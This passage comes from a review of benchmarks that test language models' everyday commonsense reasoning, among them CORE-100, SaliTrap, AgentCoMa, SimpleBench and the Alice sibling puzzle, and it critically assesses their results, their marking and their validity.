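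CORE-100 confirmed that models have the most trouble with presence constraints. When the constraint applied, the models chose correctly in 73% of answers to the 16 presence scenarios and in 92% to 100% of answers to the other kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence questions right, but GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. In one scenario, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models said "drive" 46% of the time. The models wrongly applied constraints at similar rates in every kind of scenario, between 19% and 28%.

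Li and colleagues also tested versions that state the prerequisite, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Compared with a version that added an irrelevant remark about the couch's fabric, this raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The strongest models hardly improved, since they already made almost no constraint-present errors.

### A marker who knows the constraint

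CORE-100 uses two labelled options, so a simple program can read off the answer. Free answers need a judge, and testers often tell a judge model what each question is supposed to test. To see how this affects the marking, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 CORE-100 responses under two sets of instructions. One set contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. The other also included the constraint from the original scenario, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even when the question was the version without that constraint.

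With the plain instructions, the judge agreed with the program on all 480 responses. With the constraint in its instructions, it agreed on all 360 responses where the constraint applied, but on only 25 of the 120 where it did not. Of those 120, 96 were correct, and the judge marked 95 of them wrong. A tester relying on this judge would have concluded that the models applied absent constraints in 99% of these responses, when they did so in 20%.

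HOB's judge received better instructions, which indicated when the constraint was absent. Even so, the two human markers agreed with the judge less often on questions without the constraint (75% and 87%) than on those with it (89% to 97%). A test that measures accuracy only on questions with the constraint would not reveal either problem.

### Requests that cannot work

Each of the 1,145 items in SaliTrap, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, asks for help with a plan that cannot work. The model has to point this out, rather than just choose between two sensible options. One item asks how many trips a worker will need to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, what the job will cost and how to schedule the staff. The sand would run straight out of the funnel. Another asks how much change a supermarket will give to someone paying with amusement-park tokens,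 and a third asks for a study plan to raise the mark on an exam that is already over.

The items contain six distracting numbers on average, and models avoided the trap less often in items with more numbers. But these were different items, so something else about them may have made them harder. HOB's three-version scenarios are better evidence that a stronger cue causes more errors.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of items, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 scored below 30%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 8.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem but went along with the request anyway in 13.5% of items. It carried out the task in another 31.1%, a figure that apparently includes some cases where it objected late, since the published rates would otherwise add up to more than 100%.

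The marking is strict enough that a reply could fail if it mentions the funnel's hole and then works out that the job would take 38 trips with a bucket, although many users would find that reply helpful. Some items also need more than everyday knowledge. One depends on whether a compass works in a magnetic field that extends for two kilometres and has a strength of 15,000 gauss, about the same as inside a hospital MRI scanner. Wu and colleagues report no human baseline, so nobody knows how many people would spot each problem.

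The scores also reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the items. Language models generated candidates, four strong models took turns attempting them, and Wu and colleagues kept those that a model failed. When a model avoided a trap, another model rewrote the item to hide the trap better. Bowman and Dahl's objection to tests built from model failures therefore applies, and Wu and colleagues say that SaliTrap does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The four filtering models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the 12 models tested. If each had filtered a quarter of the items and still failed all of those, it could score at most 75%, and Claude Opus 4.7's 54.8% would mean that it avoided about 73% of the traps that other models had filtered. This rough calculation shows how much the selection may matter.

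#### Do the models know better?

Wu and colleagues found that models often know the fact they fail to use. They took cases in which four models had pointed out the problem but complied, and asked the same models, without the surrounding story, whether a statement of the impossible step was realistic. The models rejected it in 90% to 97% of cases.

This is good evidence about those cases, but the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers, so there was the least doubt that they had noticed it. The experiment did not cover the more informative cases, in which a model made no objection. It also included no true statements, so a model that called everything unrealistic would have done well.

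Missing facts cannot explain some models' wrong answers to the car-wash question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving would make sense only if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was at home. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user's car was parked in the driveway, it still recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials.

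### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) covers a wider range of traps, but has only five questions in each of its 20 categories. One question asks whether to walk to the repair dock or sail the boat there. Another asks whether someone whose internet is down should search online for a solution or call the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%. The category about objects that have to be present was one of the two hardest, with an average score of 40%.

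Tang says that an average adult would answer every question correctly within seconds, but did not test people, and Opper's 71.5% gives reason to doubt it. The internet question is also less clear than it looks, because many people could search on a phone with mobile data. Tang reports asking each question ten times, which would give 1,000 answers per model, but the published totals are out of 300, which fits three runs. If so, each category score comes from 15 answers, and one answer changes it by almost seven points. The 13 points that GPT-5.4 gained in the presence category with extended thinking would amount to two answers.

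### Can a better prompt fix the problem?

If models have the knowledge but do not apply it, telling them to check for hidden conditions should help. Studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether it does.

Wu and colleagues tried three short instructions on two models. The best one told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's real-world requirements, and to stop if they did not. With it, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, went from avoiding 25.9% of the traps to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 13.4% to 42.5%. Gains across the three instructions ranged from 18 to 31 points.

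Jo found an even larger gain on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no instructions, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials. When Jo told it to describe the Situation, Task, Action and Result (STAR), a method for answering job interview questions, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. Jo attributes this to the "Task" step. In all 17 successful answers, the model had written a goal about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three failures it had written a goal about the person. Once the model had written the goal about the car, its next predictions depended on it. Adding details about the user and the situation to the STAR instructions raised the score to 20 out of 20.

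In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the gain mostly disappeared when the same STAR instructions were placed inside the prompt of a working interview-coaching product, which had grown to more than 60 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 of 100 trials with the short prompt, but in 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 with two versions of the long one. Jo argues that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" caused the drop by encouraging the model to state a conclusion before it reasons. In one answer, the model first recommended walking, then went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

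In the follow-up, however, Jo did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so STAR may have contributed little to the perfect score. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 60 words or fewer, either of which could have hurt the model's performance.

Li and colleagues found that extra instructions gave almost no benefit on CORE-100. They tested four models with each of three instructions, which were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, with DeepSeek R1's selectivity rising by 0.04 when it was told to break the goal into steps. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions left its accuracy unchanged when the constraint was present, but made it apply absent constraints 5 points more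 often.

#### What could explain the disagreement?

Part of the answer is that every question in SaliTrap and Jo's studies contains the constraint. A model that objected to every request would score 100% on SaliTrap, and one of Wu and colleagues' instructions warns that the question may contain an impossible premise. Such an instruction could raise the score by making a model more likely to object in general. For example, when Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable, its accuracy on CORE-100 questions with the constraint hardly changed, but the rate at which it applied absent constraints rose from 12% to about 43%. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

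Increased suspicion does not explain everything, however. On HOB, the instruction to list the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries from 72% to 82% when the constraint was present, and from 59% to 71% when it was absent. A model that had only become more cautious would have got worse when the constraint was absent. Llama 4 Scout improved from 28% to 58% without the constraint but fell from 67% to 57% with it, so its overall score rose even though it did worse on the questions that the instruction was meant to help with.

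The models also had different amounts of room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on the car-wash question, and the two models on SaliTrap started at 13% and 26%. On CORE-100, the four models already got between 87% and 100% of the constraint-present questions right. But GPT-5.4 got only 47% of the presence questions right. Those questions account for practically all its constraint-present errors, and none of the instructions raised its overall constraint-present accuracy by even half a point. The instructions evidently did not help with presence questions, the kind on which Jo's instructions had worked so well.

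The reason may be the order in which models reason and answer. CORE-100 required the choice on the first line, so an instruction to think step by step could not affect the choice unless the model reasoned in hidden steps first. Jo's long prompt had much the same effect. If this explanation is right, the instructions work when a model writes its reasoning before its answer and fail otherwise. Neither Jo nor Li and colleagues tested this across the two kinds of set-up.

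SaliTrap's instructions may also work partly by giving models permission to point out a problem and stop. GLM-5.1 originally noticed the problem but still complied in 44% of items, and the instruction tells it what to do about a problem it can already notice. Models don't need this permission on CORE-100, because choosing the right option never means refusing a request.

A direct test would try the instructions from Wu and colleagues and from Jo on matched pairs and let the models reason before answering. Until someone does that, the large gains show only that instructions can change models' answers when a constraint applies, not that models have become better at recognizing when one applies.

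### Later models

The newest models in these studies come from the first half of 2026. Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July 2026, but the models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer versions had already replaced. SaliTrap includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks asked consumer chat services a version of the car-wash question in May 2026, once in each setting. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. GPT-5.5 recommended walking with its thinking mode off and driving with it on, while GPT-5.4 recommended walking either way. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes, but a smaller Qwen model passed in both of its modes. DeepSeek R1 passed after failing in April. With thinking off, four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word, so these are probably not four independent failures.

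Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* puts users' questions to many models. In an undated session with 50 models, 36 of 49 votes went to walking. In a single run with only Claude Opus 4.8, Opper recorded the answer "drive" with the right explanation, that the car has to be at the car wash.

Results on this question are now harder to interpret because it went viral and may be in the models' training data. chorrocks raises this possibility for Claude, and Li and colleagues say such exposure may have inflated the constraint-present scores on CORE-100. Matched pairs reduce the problem, since a model that has memorised "drive" will get the gift-card version wrong. None of these tests includes the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models.

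## Do benchmark scores show a general ability?

Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts performance on other tasks that need the same ability. For example, people who pass a driving theory test should, on average, drive better than people who fail it. If they don't, the test is not measuring what drivers need to know. Similarly, if a benchmark measures common sense, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that depend on everyday knowledge. A benchmark can meet this standard despite some faulty questions, or fail it despite having none.

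Gevers and Daelemans tested this in August 2026 with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They ranked the models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, SocialIQA and PIQA, and on a repaired version of each: WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, the filtered SocialIQA and PIQA-RUP, which rewords PIQA's questions. They then ranked the models on eight other tasks.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Number of items |
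|---|---|---|
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 |
| False Beliefs | What a person with wrong information believes | about 192 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests but does not state | about 121 |
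| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 |
| TRIP | Whether the physical events in a story are possible | about 100 |

All eight require implicit inference. In a typical false-belief problem, Ben puts the milk in the fridge and leaves, and Anna moves it to the table. Ben will look in the fridge, because he does not know that Anna moved it.

### Comparing two rankings

Gevers and Daelemans measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If n models have no tied scores and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

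ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a task, four of them differ by one place. Then Σd² = 4, and Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

A high correlation does not show that the benchmark measures common sense. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two unrelated tests can rank models similarly, just as children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. A partial correlation removes the influence of such a third factor. With a single factor z, the partial correlation between x and y is

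(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If a benchmark and a task correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.17, so size accounts for most of the apparent link.

Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on three tests that need no common sense. BLiMP tests grammar, GPQA-Diamond asks very hard science questions, and their selection from MMLU-Redux covers algebra, formal logic and college mathematics. The partial correlation shows whether models that score higher on a commonsense benchmark than these controls predict also score higher than predicted on the other tasks.

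### Which scores carried over?

Before these controls, benchmark scores mainly predicted performance on False Beliefs and TRIP. They also predicted accuracy on SARC7, but less consistently when Gevers and Daelemans used a measure that gives every answer category equal weight. On that measure, models that did better on several benchmarks did significantly worse on Implicature.

Benchmark rankings were a poor guide to choosing a model for a task. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average. With 23 models, two unrelated rankings would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks did only modestly better than chance.

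No correlation remained statistically significant after the full controls and a correction for the large number of comparisons, so general ability probably explains part of the original pattern. MMLU-Redux scores also predicted False Beliefs scores, although MMLU-Redux's questions about algebra and logic have nothing to do with what people believe.

The controlled result is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems. With only 23 models and so many factors to control for, a partial correlation would have to be roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, even without the correction. The study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Some of the estimates were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

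Gevers and Daelemans also tried to predict the scores of unfamiliar models. They fitted a formula to five model families, used it to predict the sixth, and repeated this for each family. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For accuracy on False Beliefs, model size and the three control tests alone gave an R² of about −0.28, and adding benchmark scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, it rose from about 0.04 to 0.45. Presupposition also improved, but only to 0.24, and predictions for CEI and SARC7 stayed worse than guessing the average.

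This suggests that the benchmark scores contain some useful information, but not necessarily about common sense. Nine of the 23 models are Pythia and OPT models from 2022 and 2023 without instruction training, and the other 14 are newer and have had it. The formula could not control for model family because it was always tested on a family that was not used to fit it. A benchmark score might therefore improve the predictions partly because it indicates how modern a model is.

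If the benchmarks measured separate kinds of common sense, SocialIQA scores should predict performance on social tasks better than on physical ones, and PIQA scores should do the opposite. Overall, benchmarks predicted performance on tasks from their own subject slightly worse than on tasks from other subjects. Physical tasks came closest to the expected pattern, but not consistently. A high SocialIQA score is therefore poor evidence of specifically social reasoning.

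#### Do repaired benchmarks predict better?

Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better at predicting accuracy on the other tasks. The table gives each version's correlation with that accuracy, averaged over all eight.

| Benchmark | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.379 | 0.373 |
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| SocialIQA | 0.279 | 0.282 |

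Three of the four repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals did, so they could hardly predict anything different. The exception was WinoWhat, which had a correlation of only 0.35 with False Beliefs, compared with 0.88 for the original WinoGrande.

WinoGrande's extra shortcuts are unlikely to make it a better measure of common sense. It may predict False Beliefs scores better than its reworded version does because rewording lowered many models' scores towards the 50% expected from guessing. Chance largely decides the order of models that score close to that level, so their ranking cannot predict much. False Beliefs may also reward some of the same surface cues as WinoGrande. The correlations cannot distinguish these explanations, but they show that removing faults from a benchmark does not guarantee better predictions.

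#### How far do these results apply?

The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters and came out between 2022 and 2024. None is close to the strongest models of late 2026. Those newer models also score close together on the older benchmarks, so the differences between their scores are of little use for predicting anything else.

Some of the other tasks are too small to measure a model precisely. CEI has 31 items, so one answer changes the score by more than three points, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%. Noise this large weakens the correlation between benchmark and task scores, even if the benchmark and the task need the same ability. The poor predictions for CEI are therefore weak evidence against the benchmarks.

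Gevers and Daelemans used cloze scoring throughout, which prevents a model from reasoning before it answers. Some of the agreement between tests may come from this shared method, and some of the disagreement may arise because it suits some tasks badly. The eight tasks are short language tests, so the study does not show whether benchmark scores predict how well a model helps someone plan a move or cook a meal.

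### Stored facts or reasoning?

One reason a score may fail to carry over is that it mixes remembered facts with reasoning.

In *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (2025), Lian, Sun and colleagues tried to separate the two with a framework called ReComSBench. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write several lines of reasoning for each question. Of those that reached the labeled answer, they kept the one that used the fewest facts, then removed any facts the question already stated. They measure how much reasoning the question needs by the number of facts left.

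One CommonsenseQA item asks where all animals live and gives the choices the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, meadows and zoos. A model has to take into account, for instance, that animals need air and water, that the moon has neither, and that "all" rules out places where only some animals live.

Lian and colleagues then sorted the questions by the number of facts each one needed. Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.1% of the easiest third of CommonsenseQA correctly and 59.3% of the hardest third, a gap of 24.8 points. When they added the needed facts to each question, the gap shrank to 6.9 points and overall accuracy rose from 73.2% to 83.8%, eliminating about 40% of the errors.

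This does not cleanly separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by poor reasoning, because the "facts" include conclusions that the model reached while reasoning. In the example about animals, one of them is that the moon cannot support animals, which eliminates an option. The facts also come from a line of reasoning that ended at the right answer, so they may reveal that answer. A model could do better with them even if it was not missing any basic facts.

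The measure of difficulty has a similar weakness. Some questions may need a long list of facts because the gold label is doubtful and hard to justify. Lian and colleagues accept that a model's list may not match what a question really requires. They found similar trends with facts written by another small model, Gemma 2. But they also compared pairs of similar explanations, one leading to a right answer and one to a wrong answer. Picking the explanation that contained more of the needed facts identified the one with the right answer only 54.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

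#### Does a model use the facts it has?

Another approach is to test the same fact in several ways. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, who are not the team behind CORE-100, built 39,000 sets of questions from ATOMIC, the collection of everyday inferences behind SocialIQA. Their benchmark, CoCo, has three kinds of question, each with five options:

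- A memorization question asks for one stored inference, such as how someone feels after playing a football game. The gold label is "feel tired".
- A comprehension question replaces the event with a more general one, such as playing a sport or doing something tiring.
- An application question combines two or three inferences. For example, it may ask what someone wants to do after experiencing the effect of a football game. The answer is to rest, because football makes people tired and tired people want to rest.

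Each application question comes with separate questions about the inferences it needs. Li and colleagues used these to calculate faithfulness, the share of correctly answered application questions for which the model also got all the separate questions right. They also calculated the reverse, the share of application questions the model got right when it had answered all the separate questions correctly.

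| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization questions | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| Application questions | 65.2% | 87.8% |
| Faithfulness | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Application questions when all the separate inferences were right | 75.1% | 93.5% |

In about half the cases where GPT-4o answered an application question correctly, it did not answer all the separate questions correctly. Prompting it to recall the relevant facts before answering raised faithfulness to 55.5%.

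The following figures are rough estimates from the published scores; Li and colleagues do not report them. GPT-4o answered about 58% of the application questions correctly when it had missed at least one of the separate inferences, and 75% when it had them all. For people, the figures were about 56% and 93%. Having all the inferences therefore helped people much more than it helped GPT-4o, which fits the idea that the model often had the relevant knowledge without using it.

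Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the questions. The options for how someone feels after a football game include "feel happy" and "get hurt". Both are reasonable, but a model that chooses either one is marked as not knowing that football is tiring. If it then correctly answers that the person wants a rest, CoCo records the answer as unfaithful. One of the researchers tried 100 of the questions and scored only 87%. Li and colleagues also found cases where a model reached the right answer using facts they had not listed, though they considered such cases rare.

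### Longer chains of inference

If models can use facts but lose track when they have to combine many of them, accuracy should fall as the chain of inferences gets longer. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCoRE* with questions that need 2 to 11 steps. They wrote a knowledge base by hand, with 707 things and people, 11 kinds of situation and 939 rules, and a program combined these into 100,000 questions in Chinese and English. Because the program derives every answer by rule, it can record each step, and crowd workers don't have to label the answers.

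One question is about a zoo that keeps a carp, a duck, a turkey and a fox in four enclosures. The animal in enclosure 3 has four fewer legs than the one in enclosure 4, and the animal in enclosure 2 can swim. Which animal is in enclosure 1? Only the carp and the fox differ by four legs, so the carp is in 3 and the fox is in 4. Of the two birds, the duck is the swimmer, so it is in 2 and the turkey is in 1.

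Zhan and colleagues tested 13 models on 6,000 questions. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 69.8%, and the undergraduates who took a sample of the test averaged 82.4%. The models averaged 47.9% on the hardest questions. People scored far higher than the models on questions about spatial arrangements, but o1-mini scored 88.0% on the Chinese questions about time, where people averaged 80.4%. Zhan and colleagues think some people interpreted the time expressions differently.

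SCoRE gives fairly clear evidence that the models of early 2025 had trouble with long deductions, but weaker evidence that they lacked common sense. The zoo question needs only basic facts about four animals, and most of the difficulty lies in keeping track of the clues, as in a logic puzzle. Ordinary situations seldom provide just enough clues to determine a single answer. Not all of the models' errors came from the reasoning, either. Some questions have several correct options, and models sometimes stopped after finding one. Reasoning models also invented unusual exceptions. For example, o1-preview argued that a birdcage could count as an item with white flowers because someone might decorate it with them.

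### One commonsense step and one sum

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids long chains by combining just two easy steps, a choice that needs common sense followed by a single arithmetic operation. In one task, someone is deep-cleaning a kitchen and a bedroom and mopping the floors where possible. The kitchen has a tiled floor of 3.5 by 4 metres, and the bedroom has a carpeted floor of 4.5 by 5 metres. The model must work out how many square metres they mop. People don't mop carpets, so the answer is 3.5 × 4 = 14. A model that overlooked the carpet would add the bedroom and answer 36.5.

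Each task also comes as two separate questions. One asks which of the floors can be mopped, and the other gives the floor to mop and asks for its area. Alazraki and colleagues compared how often a model got both separate questions right with how often it solved the combined task, and called the difference the compositionality gap. They tested 61 models on 180 tasks and reported 16 of the models in detail. They also gave the questions to 45 people with at least a high-school education, who answered without calculators.

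| | Commonsense step alone | Arithmetic step alone | Both right when asked separately | Combined task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the 16 models | 88.1% | 89.9% | 79.8% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% | 33.3% |

The average model was about as good as people at the separate steps but 32 points worse at the combined task. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the 16 on the combined task, beat people on each step but trailed them by almost ten points on both together. Different people answered the separate and combined versions of each task, which may explain why people did slightly better on the combined one. Across all 61 models, the median score was nearly 75% for getting both separate steps right and 42% for the combined task.

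In one problem that Llama 3.3 70B got wrong, a fitness app awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When asked about this rule separately, the model correctly excluded basketball, which has ten players on the court. In the combined task, it counted a basketball session as several matches with enough players in total, and it answered seven medals instead of three.

#### Why do the models fail at both together?

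Length is not the main cause of the gap. When Alazraki and colleagues added the irrelevant numbers to the commonsense questions, most models did somewhat worse, but not nearly as badly as on the combined tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, fell only from 93.9% to 91.7%. Having two steps is not enough to cause the gap either. On Bamboogle, a test of two-step factual questions, the 16 models got both steps right in 53% of cases when asked them separately, and got the combined question right in 52%. On a test with two arithmetic steps, they were almost perfect either way.

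Alazraki and colleagues suggest that models treat tasks that mix common sense with arithmetic as pure arithmetic because such tasks are rare in their training data. They examined which internal units contributed to the answers in two small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the units for the combined task overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic question, but by only 3% with those for the commonsense question.

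That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect much of this overlap even in a model that used common sense properly. The method measures how much each unit contributes to the correct answer. The combined task and the arithmetic question have the same correct answer, a number, and almost the same text, while the commonsense question has a different kind of answer, such as a list of tools.

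A simpler explanation is that the separate commonsense question signals that there is a choice to make. Asking which floors can be mopped draws attention to the carpet. The combined question is about an area, so the model has to infer that the carpet matters, just as it has to infer that a car must be at the car wash. Worked examples in the prompt showed the models both steps, and a prompt that encouraged them to generate follow-up questions reduced the average gap only from 29 points to 27. But that prompt did not specify which follow-up question was needed. People had slightly more help, since their written instructions explained that some questions would need both common sense and arithmetic.

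The problem also appears outside arithmetic. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) combines pairs of everyday statements using "and", "or" and "neither/nor". Models did reasonably well when both statements had to be plausible and much worse when both had to be implausible.

The 61 models tested in AgentCoMa are all open-weight, have at most 141 billion parameters, and date from 2025 or earlier. In a preliminary run on eight OpenAI and Gemini models, the best solved 72% of the combined tasks, but the OpenAI models took a version with only 60 questions. Models that reason for longer before answering may have closed much of the gap since then. But among the models Alazraki and colleagues tested, those with reasoning training had as large a gap as those without it.

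## Do the best current models still lack common sense?

Most of the failures described so far come from models that have since been replaced. Observers still disagree about whether the newest models lack common sense, and their views fall into three groups.

Some, such as Gary Marcus, think current models still lack common sense. Nezhurina et al. come close to this view, writing that high benchmark scores give an "illusion of strong function" in models that fail an easy puzzle. If this view is right, models answer everyday questions correctly mainly when the questions resemble something in their training data. Small changes to a question should then lead to wrong answers, and asking again should not help.

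Others hold that models have common sense but use it unreliably. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, write that models with breakthrough results in mathematics "can still occasionally fail on elementary tasks that humans can easily solve". If this view is right, a model should solve almost every easy question at least once but not every time, and should do better with more time to think.

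It is also possible that the best models already have most of the common sense that text requires, and that most of their remaining errors come from misperceiving images. If so, they should do about as well as people on written questions, and their mistakes should cluster on questions with images.

A model can get the same average score by lacking an ability or by applying it unreliably. Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each and averages 80%. It may have missed the same 20 questions every time, or it may have answered every question correctly four times out of five. Telling these cases apart requires checking the results for each question across repeated tries.

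### SimpleBench from 2024 to 2026

SimpleBench is the best record of progress on written questions that people find easy. Its 213 multiple-choice questions test reasoning about space and time, social intelligence, and the ability to handle trick questions, which the SimpleBench team calls "linguistic adversarial robustness". With six options per question, random guessing would score about 16.7%. Each model answers every question five times and the published score is the average, according to the *SimpleBench* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

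The last column of the table below shows how much of the gap between guessing and the human baseline of 83.7% each model closed. The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from a SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025, and the September 2026 scores from Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead from Gemini 3.1 Pro in June 2026.

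| Model | Score | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8% | 2% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 41.7% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | 62.4% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 76.4% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 79.6% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 81.9% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 83.6% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 86.6% | 104% |

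GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which is worse than the roughly one in six that random guessing would get right, so something about the wrong options must have made it more likely to choose them. The SimpleBench team suspected that GPT-4o did badly because OpenAI had tuned it for uses such as mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning. Training a model to write out its steps was not enough on its own to produce a high score. Two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored only 18.1% and 22.8%, although the larger o3 reached 53.1%.

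The prompt may help the models a little. It describes them as experts at reasoning who always pick "the most realistic answer", which could lead them to consider what would really happen instead of treating a trick question as arithmetic. The team also tried a prompt written specifically for the benchmark, but it improved results only slightly.

#### How good is the human baseline?

The human score rests on nine people. They were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes about 225 answers in all, or roughly one for each question on the test. If p is the true success rate and n the number of answers, the standard error is

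√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 2.5 points,

so the human score could easily be anywhere from 79% to 89%. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the nine people as interchangeable, and a different nine might have been better or worse at such questions.

Claude Fable 5 was therefore already effectively level with people in June, when the SimpleBench site still described people as ahead of every model. For the same reason, Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead in September does not show that it is better than people. The scores do show that models went from near guessing to the human range in about two years, on questions the team wrote to expose models' weaknesses.

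This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models lack common sense altogether, at least for written multiple-choice questions. But it does not show how dependable the models are. SimpleBench averages its five runs, so its score does not show whether Fable 5.1 misses the same 13% of questions each time. Some of the questions are also public, so developers may have trained on them.

### The same puzzle with different numbers

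Nezhurina et al. examined the pattern of errors on a puzzle that states "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters, but anyone who forgets to count Alice will answer six.

Changing N and M doesn't make the puzzle harder or easier, so a model that understands it should do about equally well on every version. Nezhurina et al. made four versions with numbers up to 7 and tested GPT-4 on each one 60 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and wrong almost every time on another. The pattern was the same whether they told it to think carefully or to give only a number.

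GPT-4's errors were consistent, so asking again would have produced the same wrong answer. If it had been careless and right half the time, it would have scored about 50% on both versions. We would expect this consistency if it were responding to the particular numbers and not to the family that the puzzle describes.

Nezhurina et al. then checked whether models lacked one of the skills that the puzzle needs. They kept the opening sentence and changed the question in three ways:

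- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, so a model only has to understand how the family fits together.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, which adds one sum.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, the same as in the original puzzle, and a model has to notice that "she" means Alice is a girl.

Models solved all of these whichever numbers appeared. They could follow the family relations, do the sum and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these steps when the question was about her brother. This resembles the results on AgentCoMa, where models managed two easy steps separately but failed when they had to combine them.

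The puzzle assumes that all the siblings share the same parents, and a pedantic reader could object that a brother might have a half-sister whom Alice does not count among her own sisters. Nezhurina et al. removed this ambiguity by writing a version about male and female friends, with an extra clarifying sentence, but scores varied just as much as on the original.

One model did clearly better on average than ordinary models after extra training on a small number of worked solutions to problems that had nothing to do with Alice. Those solutions could hardly have taught it what a sister is, so it probably already had the knowledge and learned to use it more often. But its scores still varied strongly between versions of the puzzle. Nezhurina et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B on the puzzle itself, and it went from zero to strong scores on all the versions, so a high score on a familiar puzzle may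 reflect only practice. As a sign that this happens in reality, they point to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better on versions older than the model than on versions written after its release.

The reasoning models in the study include o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. The method is less dated than the scores, and Google DeepMind has since applied a similar method to current models.

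### Sixteen right answers in a row

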